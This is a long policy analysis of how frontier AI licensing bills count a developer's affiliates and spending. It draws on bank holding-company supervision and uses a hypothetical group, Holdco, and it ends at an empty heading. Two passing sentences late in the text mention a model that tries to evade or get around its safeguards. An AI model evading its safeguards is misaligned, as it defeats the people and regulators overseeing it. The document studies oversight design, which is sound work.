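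A regulator can't apply even a good definition of "affiliate" without knowing who owns each company. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to keep their ownership filings with state agencies up to date. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the June 2026 discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the forerunner of FRONTIER, left this requirement out. Without it, a federal regulator would first have to ask each developer for this information.

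Trahan has revised FRONTIER since July, and the MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft need the same scrutiny. Readers comparing the three should first look for the word "directly" in any definition of "affiliate", then for a definition of "control". If a bill has no affiliate rule, its duties may apply only to the single company that counts as the "developer".

### Adding up Holdco

Frontier AI laws use size thresholds mainly to spare small companies. SB 53 counts a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. FRONTIER's July text has two tiers, and a developer has to pass both a revenue test and a spending test to enter either one. The tests cover the previous 36 months:

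- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Its framework and its handling of risk are also subject to assessment by a licensed verification organization.

Over the past 36 months, Holdco's subsidiaries have paid and earned the following amounts, all in dealings with outsiders:

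| Company | Spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchCo | $3.2 billion | None |
| ComputeCo | $6.4 billion | None |
| ModelCo | $0.3 billion | None |
| ServeCo | $0.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Whole group | $10.5 billion | $5.6 billion |

No two of the companies together spend $10 billion, but the group's four companies combined do. The total would still meet that threshold without ModelCo's $0.3 billion, but it would fall short if any one of the other three were left out. ServeCo is also the only company with revenue, so without it the group would fail both the spending and revenue tests.

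The drafting fault in "affiliate" could exempt a group with $5.6 billion in sales from publishing a safety framework under the federal law. Because ResearchCo trained the model, the law measures it together with its affiliates. If it has none, its spending is $3.2 billion and its revenue is zero, because it has no customers and Holdco funds it with transfers. It would then fall below even the lower tier, which requires $50 million in revenue.

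SB 53 would cover the same group by a wide margin. California adds ServeCo's revenue to ResearchCo's, and ServeCo took in almost $1.9 billion last year if it earned its money at an even rate.

### Which spending counts

The $10.5 billion total assumes that every dollar is for AI development. The July text counts only spending attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether accountants expense it immediately or spread it over several years.

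Whether ServeCo's $0.6 billion counts toward the group's total depends on what it pays for. Fine-tuning models for business customers and protecting those models from theft count, but advertising and a billing system don't. Without the $0.6 billion, the total drops to $9.9 billion, and Holdco would stay out of the top tier even under a perfect definition of "affiliate".

ComputeCo's bill also includes spending that is hard to describe as development, because some of the rented machines answer customers' questions instead of training models. If ComputeCo spent more than $0.5 billion of its $6.4 billion on answering customers, the total would again fall below $10 billion. The regulator would need usage logs to settle this, since a cloud invoice may show only how many machines the group rented and for how long.

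Ball's model bill instead counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research and development, and leaves out general overhead. On one reading, a contract used 60% for training would count in full, and one used 40% for training would not count at all. This is easier to administer than FRONTIER's test, but it gives a group a reason to arrange its contracts so that none is mostly for frontier research and development.

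Because FRONTIER tests size on the first day of every month, a group near the line could enter and leave the top tier repeatedly. It could drop out just because one large payment was no longer in the 36-month window. The bill would let the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security raise the thresholds by regulation, after looking at changes in costs and efficiency, but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models for much less than $10 billion, only Congress could bring them into the top tier.

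### Canceling payments inside the group

The figures so far include only payments to outsiders. The companies in a group also pay each other, so adding up their separate accounts would count some money twice.

Suppose ComputeCo pays cloud providers $6.4 billion and then bills ResearchCo $6.4 billion for using the machines. ComputeCo's accounts show $6.4 billion in spending. ResearchCo's now show $9.6 billion, which is its own $3.2 billion plus the bill from ComputeCo. Adding ModelCo's and ServeCo's spending brings the total across the four companies to $16.9 billion. But only $10.5 billion left the group, and the internal bill didn't change how much training the machines did.

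Revenue grows in the same way. ComputeCo records the $6.4 billion from ResearchCo as revenue. If ServeCo also pays ModelCo $4.5 billion for the right to sell the model, ModelCo records that as revenue too. Total recorded revenue, including the $5.6 billion from customers, is then $16.5 billion, almost three times what customers paid.

Double counting could put a much smaller developer in the wrong tier. If a group spent $6 billion, including $4.2 billion on computing power that one subsidiary billed to another, counting the $4.2 billion twice would bring its total to $10.2 billion. A rival that did identical work inside one company would report $6 billion, so a developer's tier could depend on how many subsidiaries it has.

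Accountants routinely deal with this by canceling payments between group members when they prepare a parent company's consolidated accounts, which present the group as one company. FRONTIER's July text has no such rule, but it does measure the developer and its affiliates "collectively", and a court could reason that a group can't spend money by paying itself. It would be safer to add a sentence limiting the count to amounts that group members pay to, or receive from, people outside the group.

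The regulator couldn't just copy the total from Holdco's consolidated accounts, because accountants use a different test for which companies to include, usually starting with a majority of the votes. A company that Holdco owns 30% of might count as an affiliate under the bank test but be missing from the accounts. The regulator would then have to add that company's spending and exclude its transactions with the rest of the group.

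Moving a company out of the group changes which payments count toward the group's revenue. If Holdco sold 51% of ServeCo, a majority-ownership test would treat ServeCo as an outsider. The group would no longer count the $5.6 billion from customers, but it would count ServeCo's $4.5 billion payment to ModelCo, because that money would now come from outside. The group's revenue would then be $4.5 billion, below FRONTIER's $5 billion threshold. Holdco would keep 49% of ServeCo's profits and could set the price of the model to keep the group's revenue under $5 billion. Under the bank test, 49% is well above the ownership threshold, so ServeCo would stay in the group and the $5.6 billion would still count.

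ComputeCo is less useful for this purpose. If it left the group, its payments to cloud providers would no longer count, but ResearchCo's payments to ComputeCo would start to count, so the group's spending would stay about the same. To lower it, Holdco would have to persuade somebody else to pay for the computing.

### The $1 billion trigger and the splitting objection

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose using a company's size to decide whether frontier regulation applies to it at all, not only to sort developers into tiers. The test would be the company's spending rather than the computing power used for any one model.

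They think computing thresholds are a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when given more time to think, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Some risks also come from the company rather than the model, for instance when a developer fails to protect a valuable research secret or screen its staff. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can follow their spending more easily.

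Their sample text covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. Because the text includes planned spending, it can cover a new company before its first large training run.

The word "entity" is the weak point, because a group could split a company to avoid the threshold. ResearchCo's $3.2 billion over three years is about $1.07 billion a year, just above the threshold. If Holdco divided ResearchCo into two laboratories of equal size, each would spend about $0.53 billion a year and neither would qualify. ComputeCo, at about $2.1 billion a year, might still qualify if renting machines for training counts as research and development, even though it has only cloud contracts and no researchers.

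Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves. They reply that the law can already deal with such maneuvers through veil piercing, substantive consolidation, the integrated enterprise test and the common control tests of banking law. They add that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so an attempt to split one up in bad faith would be easy to spot. The strength of their reply depends on the four doctrines, two of which do very little here.

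### Doctrines about who pays

Veil piercing makes owners pay a company's debts if they abused its legal separateness. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite several cases on it, including *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 decision by New York's highest court. A taxi owner named Carlton had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued Carlton as well as the corporation that owned it. The court reasoned that dividing a business into small companies to limit its losses was not, on its own, an abuse. It held that the pedestrian had not alleged enough to make Carlton pay personally, but it let him amend his complaint.

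That is discouraging for a regulator facing a divided ResearchCo. The other case, *In re Phillips*, is more helpful. Colorado's supreme court accepted in 2006 that piercing can also run in reverse, so that a company's assets go toward its owner's debts. A government with a claim against Holdco might use this to reach ServeCo's cash. But piercing in either direction determines who pays an existing debt, not whether two laboratories together passed a spending threshold. Until they pass it, there is no breach and so no debt to collect.

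In bankruptcy law, substantive consolidation means that a judge pools the assets and debts of several companies and treats them as one, so creditors of a poor subsidiary can share in the assets of a rich one. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite *In re Owens Corning*, a 2005 decision in which an appeals court refused to pool a building materials maker with its subsidiaries. Banks had lent to the parent and obtained guarantees from the subsidiaries, and pooling would have made those guarantees worthless.

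The court would allow pooling only if the companies had ignored their separateness so thoroughly before the bankruptcy that creditors treated them as one, or if their affairs were now so tangled that separating them would hurt every creditor. A group with competent accountants would avoid both. The doctrine also applies only once the companies are bankrupt, which is much too late to decide who needed a license.

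### Doctrines about who counts

The integrated enterprise test fits the problem far better. Labor regulators in the United States use it to decide when several companies count as a single employer. They consider how interrelated the companies' operations are, whether the companies have common management and ownership, and whether one office controls labor relations.

The 1965 Supreme Court case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, about a radio station in Mobile, Alabama, also involved a size threshold. The National Labor Relations Board took cases only from broadcasters with at least $100,000 in yearly receipts. The station belonged to a group of stations under one owner. The Court treated the group as one enterprise and counted its combined receipts, which brought the dispute under federal law. An AI regulator would need to treat ResearchCo's two halves the same way, counting their combined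 research spending.

This test would rightly treat Holdco and its subsidiaries as one group, because the subsidiaries all work on the same models, Holdco's chief executive is also ResearchCo's president, and Holdco owns all the shares. The test also considers control of labor relations, which has little relevance to AI, so a licensing law should replace that factor with control over training and release decisions.

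Courts have not always been so willing to combine companies. In 1999 a federal appeals court in Chicago, in *Papa v. Katy Industries*, rejected the four-factor test for deciding whether an employer was large enough for discrimination laws to apply. The court would combine affiliated companies only if there were grounds to pierce the corporate veil, if the parent had directed the discrimination, or if the business had split itself up to get below the minimum size. The last ground fits a divided ResearchCo, but the government would have to prove that Holdco divided it for that purpose, and Holdco could produce a memo giving tax reasons instead.

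Common control in banking law is the strongest of the four because Congress wrote it into a statute. A company with 25% of the votes is in control whatever its motives, so the Fed doesn't have to show that anyone behaved badly. But a judge can't apply that percentage to an AI law that covers only an "entity" unless legislators add it to the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that splitting is a solvable problem, but their sample text doesn't yet solve it. They point out that there are only a small number of firms, so a regulator would notice a split, but that doesn't help if the statute doesn't cover the resulting companies. Under FRONTIER's July text, Holdco wouldn't need to hide anything, because it could hand over an accurate chart showing five companies and no intermediaries.

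Ball's model bill comes closer. Its threshold for publishing a safety framework is $1 billion in spending over 36 months, including spending by affiliates under common control. The bill still needs a rule for canceling internal payments. With that rule, the group's total would still be $10.5 billion even if Holdco divided ResearchCo into twenty laboratories.

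## How bank regulators oversee a whole group

Once a regulator identifies the companies in the Holdco group, it still has to decide what to require of those that will not hold the license. American bank regulators have dealt with the same problem since 1956. They license the bank, but they also approve its parent, inspect the parent's other subsidiaries and limit what the bank can do for them. Regulators call this consolidated supervision, meaning oversight of the whole group as well as its licensed member.

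### A charter for the bank, an approval for the parent

A bank operates under a charter from a state or from a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The charter names only the bank. A company that wants to control the bank needs separate permission from the Federal Reserve, and it then becomes a bank holding company. For example, JPMorgan Chase & Co. is a holding company, and its subsidiary JPMorgan Chase Bank has the charter.

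The *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* requires the Federal Reserve to consider the parent's finances and the competence, experience and integrity of its officers, directors and main shareholders. The Fed must also turn down a company that doesn't give adequate assurances that it will supply information about itself and any affiliate. An AI regulator with the same rule could refuse to license ResearchCo until Holdco agreed to provide ComputeCo's cloud invoices and ServeCo's usage logs.

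Approval gives the parent its own legal duties but does not let it take deposits. The Fed can enforce those duties without asking a court to pierce the corporate veil.

The act also keeps most bank holding companies out of businesses unrelated to finance, because Congress wanted to separate banking from commerce. Copying that part for AI would be drastic, since it would stop a software company or a carmaker from owning a lab.

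### Reports and examinations

A new holding company has 180 days to register with the Fed and describe its finances, its management and the dealings among its companies. After that the Fed can demand reports under oath from the parent or any subsidiary, including reports on how they monitor and control risk. It can also send examiners into each subsidiary to look for risks that might threaten the bank or the financial system. A company that knowingly or recklessly files a false report faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or 1% of its total assets if that is less. (These are the figures in the statute, before inflation adjustments.)

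The Fed has to share this work because brokers and insurers in the group usually have their own regulators. It must rely on those regulators' examination reports as far as it can, and it can't set capital requirements for a broker or insurer that already meets its own regulator's requirements. This saves companies from answering the same questions twice, but it means the Fed gets some of its information about the group from other regulators.

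If one of the parent's other businesses puts the bank at serious risk, the Fed can order the parent to give up either the business or the bank. The parent chooses which, and it normally has 120 days to complete a sale.

### Making the parent support the bank

The U.S. Code's *Source of strength* (2010) also requires a holding company to act as a "source of financial strength" for its bank, meaning that it must be able to give the bank financial assistance when the bank is in financial distress. In effect, the parent gives up part of the protection of limited liability.

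The Fed had trouble enforcing this duty while it was only a policy. In 1988 it ordered MCorp, a Texas holding company, to use its own assets to support its failing banks. MCorp sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that the Fed had no power to make it transfer the money. The Supreme Court overturned that decision the next year, but only because the lower courts should not have heard the case at that stage. Congress did not write the duty into a statute until 2010. It gave the banking agencies about a year from the law's transfer date to issue joint rules on it, and they missed the deadline.

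Even now, the Fed can't always make a parent put money into its bank. If the parent is an insurance company, its state regulator can block the payment by finding that it would seriously harm the insurer. The Fed can then order the parent to sell the bank, but the bank still doesn't get the money.

A similar duty would be a large improvement for ResearchCo, which has $5 million. Holdco would have to ensure that ResearchCo could pay the staff who monitor the model. It is less clear whether Holdco would have to pay ResearchCo's fines, because a company can owe a fine without being in distress, and a parent might argue that the duty exists to keep the subsidiary running. An AI law could avoid that argument by explicitly including penalties in the duty.

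### Limits on dealings inside the group

Money can also leave a bank through transactions with its affiliates. A parent that has put capital into a bank could have the bank lend the money to a sister company, or buy the sister's bad loans at full price. Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act restrict such transactions. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates* (2002), they limit the bank's risk and its ability to pass its federal subsidy on to affiliates. The subsidy is the advantage a bank gets from government support such as deposit insurance.

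The Federal Reserve's text of *Section 23A. Relations with affiliates* limits a bank's "covered transactions", which include lending to an affiliate, guaranteeing its debts and buying its assets or securities. These can't exceed 10% of the bank's capital stock and surplus (broadly, its owners' stake) with any one affiliate, or 20% with all affiliates together. A bank with $50 billion in capital stock and surplus could therefore have up to $5 billion outstanding with one affiliate and $10 billion in total.

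The affiliate also has to put up collateral for a loan, and the amount depends on how reliable the collateral is. For a $100 million loan, the requirements are:

| Collateral | Value required |
|---|---|
| US government debt | $100 million |
| State or local government debt | $110 million |
| Other debt, including unpaid customer bills | $120 million |
| Shares, leases or other property | $130 million |

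An affiliate can't use its own shares or bonds as collateral, because they would lose value just when the bank needed them. The bank also generally can't buy an affiliate's low-quality assets, such as loans more than 30 days overdue. If the bank lends to a customer who passes the money to an affiliate, the law treats that loan as a loan to the affiliate.

Under the Federal Reserve's text of *Section 23B. Restrictions on Transactions with Affiliates*, a bank dealing with an affiliate must get terms at least as good as it would get from an unrelated company. This applies to payments for services as well as loans. The section also prohibits advertisements suggesting that the bank will be responsible for its affiliates' debts.

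At Holdco, these limits would do little on their own, because ResearchCo has almost nothing to lend. But suppose the regulator made Holdco put $500 million into ResearchCo. Holdco could recover most of it by having ResearchCo lend $400 million to ServeCo, or pay ComputeCo three times the going rate for machines. A 10% limit would cap the loan at $50 million, and a rule on market terms would prevent the overpayment. Neither section limits dividends to the parent. Banking law restricts those separately, so an AI law would also need a rule on dividends.

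### BCCI: a bank with no supervisor for the whole

All these powers require a supervisor that can see the entire group. No regulator could do that at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which began in 1972 and grew to operate in 69 countries with about $20 billion in assets. Its parent, a Luxembourg holding company, owned two main banks, one chartered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, but BCCI ran most of its business from London.

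Each regulator had a reason to regard BCCI as someone else's responsibility. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 US Senate report, explains that Luxembourg did not supervise BCCI because the bank did no banking business there, and that the Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they chartered. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank. BCCI also split its audits between two firms, each covering half of the bank. According to *BCCI's Criminality*, another chapter of the report, Robert Mueller, then a senior Justice Department official, testified that BCCI had been "set up deliberately to avoid centralized regulatory review".

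In the 1970s John Heimann, who then supervised New York's banks, reviewed a proposed bank purchase by a young buyer who had little money of his own and was backed by BCCI. Heimann found that BCCI had no central regulator and no consolidated accounts, concluded that nobody could determine its true condition, and stopped the purchase. In 1988 supervisors from four European countries set up a joint "college" to coordinate their work on BCCI, but each was still responsible only for its own part of the group.

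BCCI entered the United States by having customers buy shares on its behalf. *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*, testimony that Fed officials Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor gave Congress in September 1991, describes how a group of Middle Eastern investors applied to buy Financial General Bankshares, a holding company with banks in several states. BCCI was their adviser, and the Fed suspected it might be the real buyer. The Fed held a hearing, collected financial statements and asked the CIA and two government departments about the investors. The investors and their lawyers assured the Fed that BCCI was not financing the deal. The Fed approved the purchase in August 1981, and the company became First American.

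The assurances were false. BCCI had made sham loans to customers who held shares in First American's parent, with side agreements that the customers would never have to repay and that BCCI could sell the shares and keep the profit. The share register in the United States listed only the customers. BCCI's most senior managers kept the side agreements abroad, in files that even its auditors apparently couldn't see. In December 1990 a Fed official read an auditor's report in London, which showed that BCCI had more than $1 billion in loans outstanding against the shares.

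Corrigan and colleagues maintain that the Fed had no evidence of lying in 1981 and that the law did not let it refuse an application on suspicion. The Senate investigators were harsher, finding that the Fed had had "substantial circumstantial evidence" of BCCI's role and later missed obvious warnings. They gave most of the credit for exposing BCCI to Manhattan prosecutor Robert Morgenthau. The Fed officials were defending their own agency, but the Senate report agrees that the Fed would have refused the purchase if it had known the truth. American law gave the Fed authority over First American's parent, but the proof of who owned that parent was in a foreign group that no one supervised.

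Auditors warned the Bank of England of fraud at BCCI in the spring of 1990, but the Bank of England tried to save BCCI and tentatively agreed to let it reorganize as three separate banks. After auditors reported a massive fraud, regulators in several countries seized BCCI on July 5, 1991, and by the end of the month 44 countries had closed its offices. BCCI had about a million depositors outside the United States. Americans lost little because the Fed had never let BCCI itself take deposits from the general public. An official British inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham concluded that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long, according to the government's statement in Hansard (1992).

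### The Basel Committee's response

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators from the main industrial countries, responded a year after the collapse. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four rules:

1. Every international bank and banking group should have a home supervisor that can oversee all of it. This supervisor must check the group's consolidated figures for itself and be able to prevent structures that obstruct supervision.
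2. A bank needs consent from both its home supervisor and the host country's before it opens an office or subsidiary abroad.
3. Home supervisors should have the right to collect information from a bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host country's regulator finds that any of this is missing, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The fourth rule helps enforce the others by letting countries refuse entry to banks that are poorly supervised at home. A country that wants to be a banking center therefore can't attract much business by leaving banks alone. A host country can still admit a poorly supervised group, but it must then supervise the local operation itself. Congress had already moved in this direction in 1991, and the Fed must now reject a foreign bank's application to acquire an American bank if the foreign bank lacks comprehensive consolidated supervision at home.

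The standards were an agreement among supervisors, and countries had to change their own laws to carry them out. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in a George Washington University law journal, argued that they did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could exploit. Some of that criticism seems fair, since the Basel Committee (1996) later published 29 recommendations to deal with problems in applying the standards.

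A country that licenses AI could adopt the fourth rule without a treaty. If Holdco reincorporated in a country with no AI regulator, the United States could refuse to license ResearchCo until Holdco accepted American supervision of the whole group.

### Passive parents in the EU

The EU also requires the parent of a banking group to get approval, but it exempts parents that only hold shares. Article 21a of its capital requirements directive sets these conditions for the exemption:

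- The parent's main activity is owning subsidiaries.
- The authorities have not chosen it as the company to which they would apply their rescue or wind-down plan if the group failed.
- A subsidiary bank has taken responsibility for the group's compliance, and has the means and legal authority to carry it out.
- The parent makes no management, operational or financial decisions that affect the group or its financial subsidiaries.
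- Nothing stands in the way of supervising the group as a whole.

An exempt parent is still part of the group for supervisory purposes, so its accounts and debts still count.

Holdco would not qualify, because its board sets the training budget and its chief executive approves each run. A family trust might qualify if it owned all of Holdco's shares and left every decision to Holdco. The condition about legal authority matters most for AI. ServeCo couldn't take responsibility for the group until it had the power to give orders to its sister companies, probably through binding contracts with each of them.

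### Industrial loan companies in the United States

American law has a more generous exception for parents of industrial loan companies, a type of state-chartered bank. Federal bank holding company law does not count an industrial loan company as a "bank" if, in March 1987, its state required such companies to have federal deposit insurance or was considering a law to require it. The company must also meet one of three conditions: it offers no checking-style accounts, it has less than $100 million in assets, or it has had no change of control since 1987. A parent that owns only exempt banks of this kind is not a bank holding company, so it is not subject to the Fed's consolidated supervision or the ban on owning commercial businesses. BMW, for example, owns an industrial loan company in Utah.

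The exception was controversial. Walmart applied to open an industrial loan company in 2005 but withdrew two years later, after banks, unions and members of Congress objected. Supporters argue that a state regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) already supervise these banks, and that the banks must follow the limits on dealings with affiliates. Critics reply that no federal agency oversees the parent company as the Fed would.

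Congress has since applied the source-of-strength duty to any company that controls an insured bank, even if it is not a bank holding company. A 2020 FDIC rule also requires new parents outside the Fed's supervision to agree to examinations and yearly reports, and to commit to maintaining the bank's capital. A commercial parent can therefore keep its other businesses while accepting duties related to the bank. This is a more realistic model for a software company that owns an AI lab than full supervision of everything the company sells.

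### Adding a layer or a fence

Regulators can also change a group's structure. Since 2016 the Fed has required a foreign bank with at least $50 billion in American assets, not counting those held by its branches, to put its American subsidiaries under a single American company, called an intermediate holding company. This company has to meet its own capital and liquidity requirements. The Fed can then supervise one American parent that has money in the country, even if the top parent is in Zurich or Tokyo.

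Britain uses ring-fencing, which means legally separating one business from the rest of its group and limiting dealings between them. Since 2019 the largest British banking groups have had to keep ordinary customers' deposits in a separate bank. The rule originally applied to groups with more than £25 billion in such deposits, and the government raised the threshold to £35 billion in 2025. A ring-fenced bank can't do most kinds of securities trading, and it must deal with the rest of its group as it would with outsiders. It should therefore be able to keep serving depositors even if the group's investment bank fails.

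Both measures are expensive for the companies, which lose some freedom to move money to where it would earn the most. They also require a clear definition of what belongs inside the new structure. British legislators could write one fairly easily because deposits are easy to identify.

### Two supervisors that failed in 2008

AIG, an insurance group with about $1 trillion in assets, had a supervisor for the whole group and still needed a government rescue in September 2008. Because AIG owned a small savings bank, its parent company came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that mostly dealt with savings banks. Another subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, had sold contracts that obliged it to pay if mortgage securities lost value. When those securities fell in value, it could not provide the cash its customers demanded. The government eventually committed about $182 billion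 to the rescue.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, concluded in 2011 that the agency had failed to use its authority. The commission found that the agency lacked the ability to supervise a group of AIG's size, did not recognize the danger in the contracts and did not understand that it was responsible for the entire company. The agency's former director told the commission that even in September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on the contracts. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

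The other failure involved the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which began a voluntary program for investment banks in 2004. European rules would have imposed extra requirements on the banks' European operations unless a home regulator supervised the whole group. Five large investment banks joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC got access to their parent companies, and in return the banks could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerages needed.

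By late September 2008, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had been forced into sales, Lehman was bankrupt, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Fed. The SEC's inspector general found that its staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns, including its large holdings of mortgage securities and its heavy borrowing, but had not made it reduce either. Bear Stearns was meeting the SEC program's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program and blamed its voluntary design, which let the banks leave whenever they liked.

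Cox's explanation is incomplete. Supervisors are reluctant to press hard on a firm that can leave, but the SEC's staff also failed to act on information it already had. At AIG, where supervision was compulsory, the agency had legal power but too little expertise. An AI regulator could easily have a similar problem if Congress gave it authority over a whole corporate group but only enough staff to inspect one subsidiary.

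### How far the comparison with banks holds

Most of the bank rules control amounts of money. Section 23A works because a bank can lend an affiliate 10% of its capital and keep the rest, and because the loan appears in both companies' accounts. A 10% limit would not work for model weights, because if ResearchCo sends a copy to ServeCo, ServeCo has the whole model. ResearchCo still has its own copy, and its files look the same as before, unlike a bank's accounts after a loan.

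Copying is also fast. A model with 2 trillion weights of one byte each would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The Fed's 120-day period for a sale is far too long to prevent that. An affiliate can return money that a bank wrongly sent it, but a sale might not help with copied weights, since it would not remove copies that the rest of the group had already made.

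A regulator could still ring-fence the weights by controlling who has access to them. For instance, it could require ResearchCo to keep every copy on its own machines. ServeCo would pass customers' questions to those machines and return the answers without holding the weights. The rule about outsiders would also carry over, so giving the weights to a contractor who passed them to ServeCo would count as giving them to ServeCo. This fence would protect against theft and unauthorized transfers, but not against a dangerous model that ResearchCo itself trains and runs. The British fence, by contrast, protects something inside it that the public wants to keep safe.

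Measurement is a harder problem, because AI has no equivalent of bank capital. Capital is roughly the amount a bank can lose before it can't pay its creditors, and bank supervisors agree on it as a measure of safety. They can require more of it from a risky bank and tell a parent how much to add. AI regulators can count computing power, but that can be a poor guide, as o1-mini showed. They can also test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or tries to evade its safeguards, but no formula turns the results into an amount of safety that they could tell Holdco to supply.

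Capital is an imperfect measure too, as Bear Stearns showed, and bank supervisors don't rely on it alone. Many of their powers involve no calculation. The Fed can question a parent's directors, take sworn reports from any subsidiary and send examiners to check how a group controls its risks. AI examiners could use the same powers to read access logs, interview engineers and compare the safety framework with what staff actually do.

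The financial duties would also still work for financial problems. Holdco can put money into ResearchCo to pay for security staff, fines and compensation to victims, and a regulator can measure whether it has done so. But Holdco can't undo the theft of a model with money, so an AI regulator would have to act earlier than a bank supervisor usually does. The regulator would need the power to order ResearchCo's engineers to stop a run or cut off access within minutes, and to hold Holdco responsible if anyone in the group obstructed them.

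## Choosing the license holder and binding its parent

Bank regulators license the bank and separately approve its parent. An AI regulator could do the same with ResearchCo and Holdco, but that is only one of five choices:

- The operating company alone: ResearchCo holds the license, and Holdco has no duties.
- The top parent alone: Holdco holds the license and answers for its subsidiaries.
- An intermediate holding company: Holdco moves its four AI subsidiaries under a new company, MidCo, which holds the license.
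- A joint license: ResearchCo, ComputeCo, ModelCo and ServeCo hold one license together.
- The operating company with an approved parent: ResearchCo holds the license, and Holdco signs an agreement with the regulator that gives it stated duties.

The regulator can compare the candidate companies by asking whether the holder can stop a training run, whether it has the staff, weights and money, and whether a court can reach it. It should also ask whether revoking the license would stop the work, and how much unrelated business the license would bring under supervision. Holdco has so far been an American group that does only AI, which makes some of these questions too easy. This comparison therefore assumes that Holdco is a Singapore company that also owns a furniture maker, and that the law forbids anyone to train a frontier model without a license.

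| License holder | Can it stop a run? | Staff, weights and money | Can a court reach it? | Does revocation stop the work? | Unrelated business drawn in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchCo alone | Yes, within minutes | Has the staff and stores the weights, but has only $5 million | Yes, but probably not Holdco | Yes, until Holdco applies through a new subsidiary | None |
| Holdco alone | Only by giving orders to its subsidiaries | Has the money, but no researchers | Not reliably, unless it consents | Yes, in all four AI subsidiaries | The furniture maker |
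| MidCo | Only by giving orders to its subsidiaries | Controls the staff and weights, but has only the money Holdco leaves there | Yes, if it is an American company | Yes, until Holdco forms another MidCo | None |
| Joint license | Yes, through ResearchCo or ComputeCo | Have all three between them | Yes, but probably not Holdco | Yes, until Holdco forms new subsidiaries | None |
| ResearchCo with Holdco as approved parent | Yes, within minutes, and Holdco can't overrule it | Has the staff and stores the weights, with Holdco's money behind it | Yes, both companies | Yes, and the regulator can hold Holdco's record against any new applicant | Only what concerns frontier AI |

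### The operating company alone

The case for licensing only ResearchCo is that the people who can prevent an accident should have the legal duty to do so. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites on this principle. Under ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a subsidiary that applies for a license must show that it will be the "controlling mind" on the site, with independent authority. Its parent may still have a strategic role, for instance in funding.

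The applicant also needs secure rights to the site, including the right to keep others out, for as long as the site will be dangerous. For a power reactor, that can be several hundred years. ResearchCo would fail a similar test for computing power, because ComputeCo holds the cloud contracts and could let someone else use the machines. Before licensing ResearchCo, a regulator could require it to hold the contracts itself or have a binding agreement giving it control of the machines.

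The British approach works only if the operating company has enough resources of its own. ONR asks the government to check each applicant's finances and insurance, and a standard license condition requires adequate money and staff. ResearchCo, with its $5 million, would probably not meet these requirements. If a regulator licensed it anyway, ResearchCo would be taking on obligations that only Holdco could pay for.

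### The top parent alone

Licensing Holdco deals with the money and also helps with risks that arise between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model trained on data about biological threats. Each might be tolerable alone but they could be dangerous together. If a different subsidiary ran each model, neither subsidiary might know enough to see the problem, but their parent could see both models.

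But Holdco's directors have other things to think about. ONR has learned from incidents in Britain and abroad that competent, experienced directors can be distracted from their company's most serious hazards. A strike at the furniture maker could easily take up a board meeting meant to cover a failed safety test.

Holdco also lacks the expertise to judge what ResearchCo tells it. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) says a license holder should be an "intelligent customer", able to specify, supervise and evaluate work that contractors do for it. Holdco's accountants and lawyers could not tell whether ResearchCo had tested a model properly. Holdco could hire people who can, but hiring enough of them to supervise training properly would duplicate much of ResearchCo.

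### An intermediate holding company

MidCo would keep the furniture maker outside the regulator's supervision. In 2010, Congress gave the Federal Reserve a similar power over certain commercial companies that own a savings bank under an old exemption. Under the U.S. Code's *Intermediate holding companies*, the Fed can make such a company put its financial business under an intermediate holding company. The Fed must do so if this is necessary to keep its supervision from extending to the company's other business.

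The top parent still has to support the intermediate company financially. The Fed can examine the parent and demand reports under oath, but only to check that it is meeting its duties under this section. This arrangement is attractive to a large, diversified company with one AI division.

If MidCo failed, it would usually be because it existed mainly on paper. Holdco could appoint three lawyers as MidCo's directors, leave it with little money and keep approving training runs itself. The regulator should refuse the license unless MidCo has its own budget, safety staff and power to approve runs.

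The banking statute also lets the parent keep internal financial functions, such as managing its own cash, outside the intermediate company. An AI law should not copy that exemption, because a frontier model that Holdco used only internally, perhaps to design furniture or manage its investments, could still be stolen or get around its safeguards.

If Holdco owned only AI companies, MidCo would add little. Holdco would pay lawyers to move contracts and shares, and the regulator would get a second company much like Holdco.

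### Joint licenses for nuclear plants

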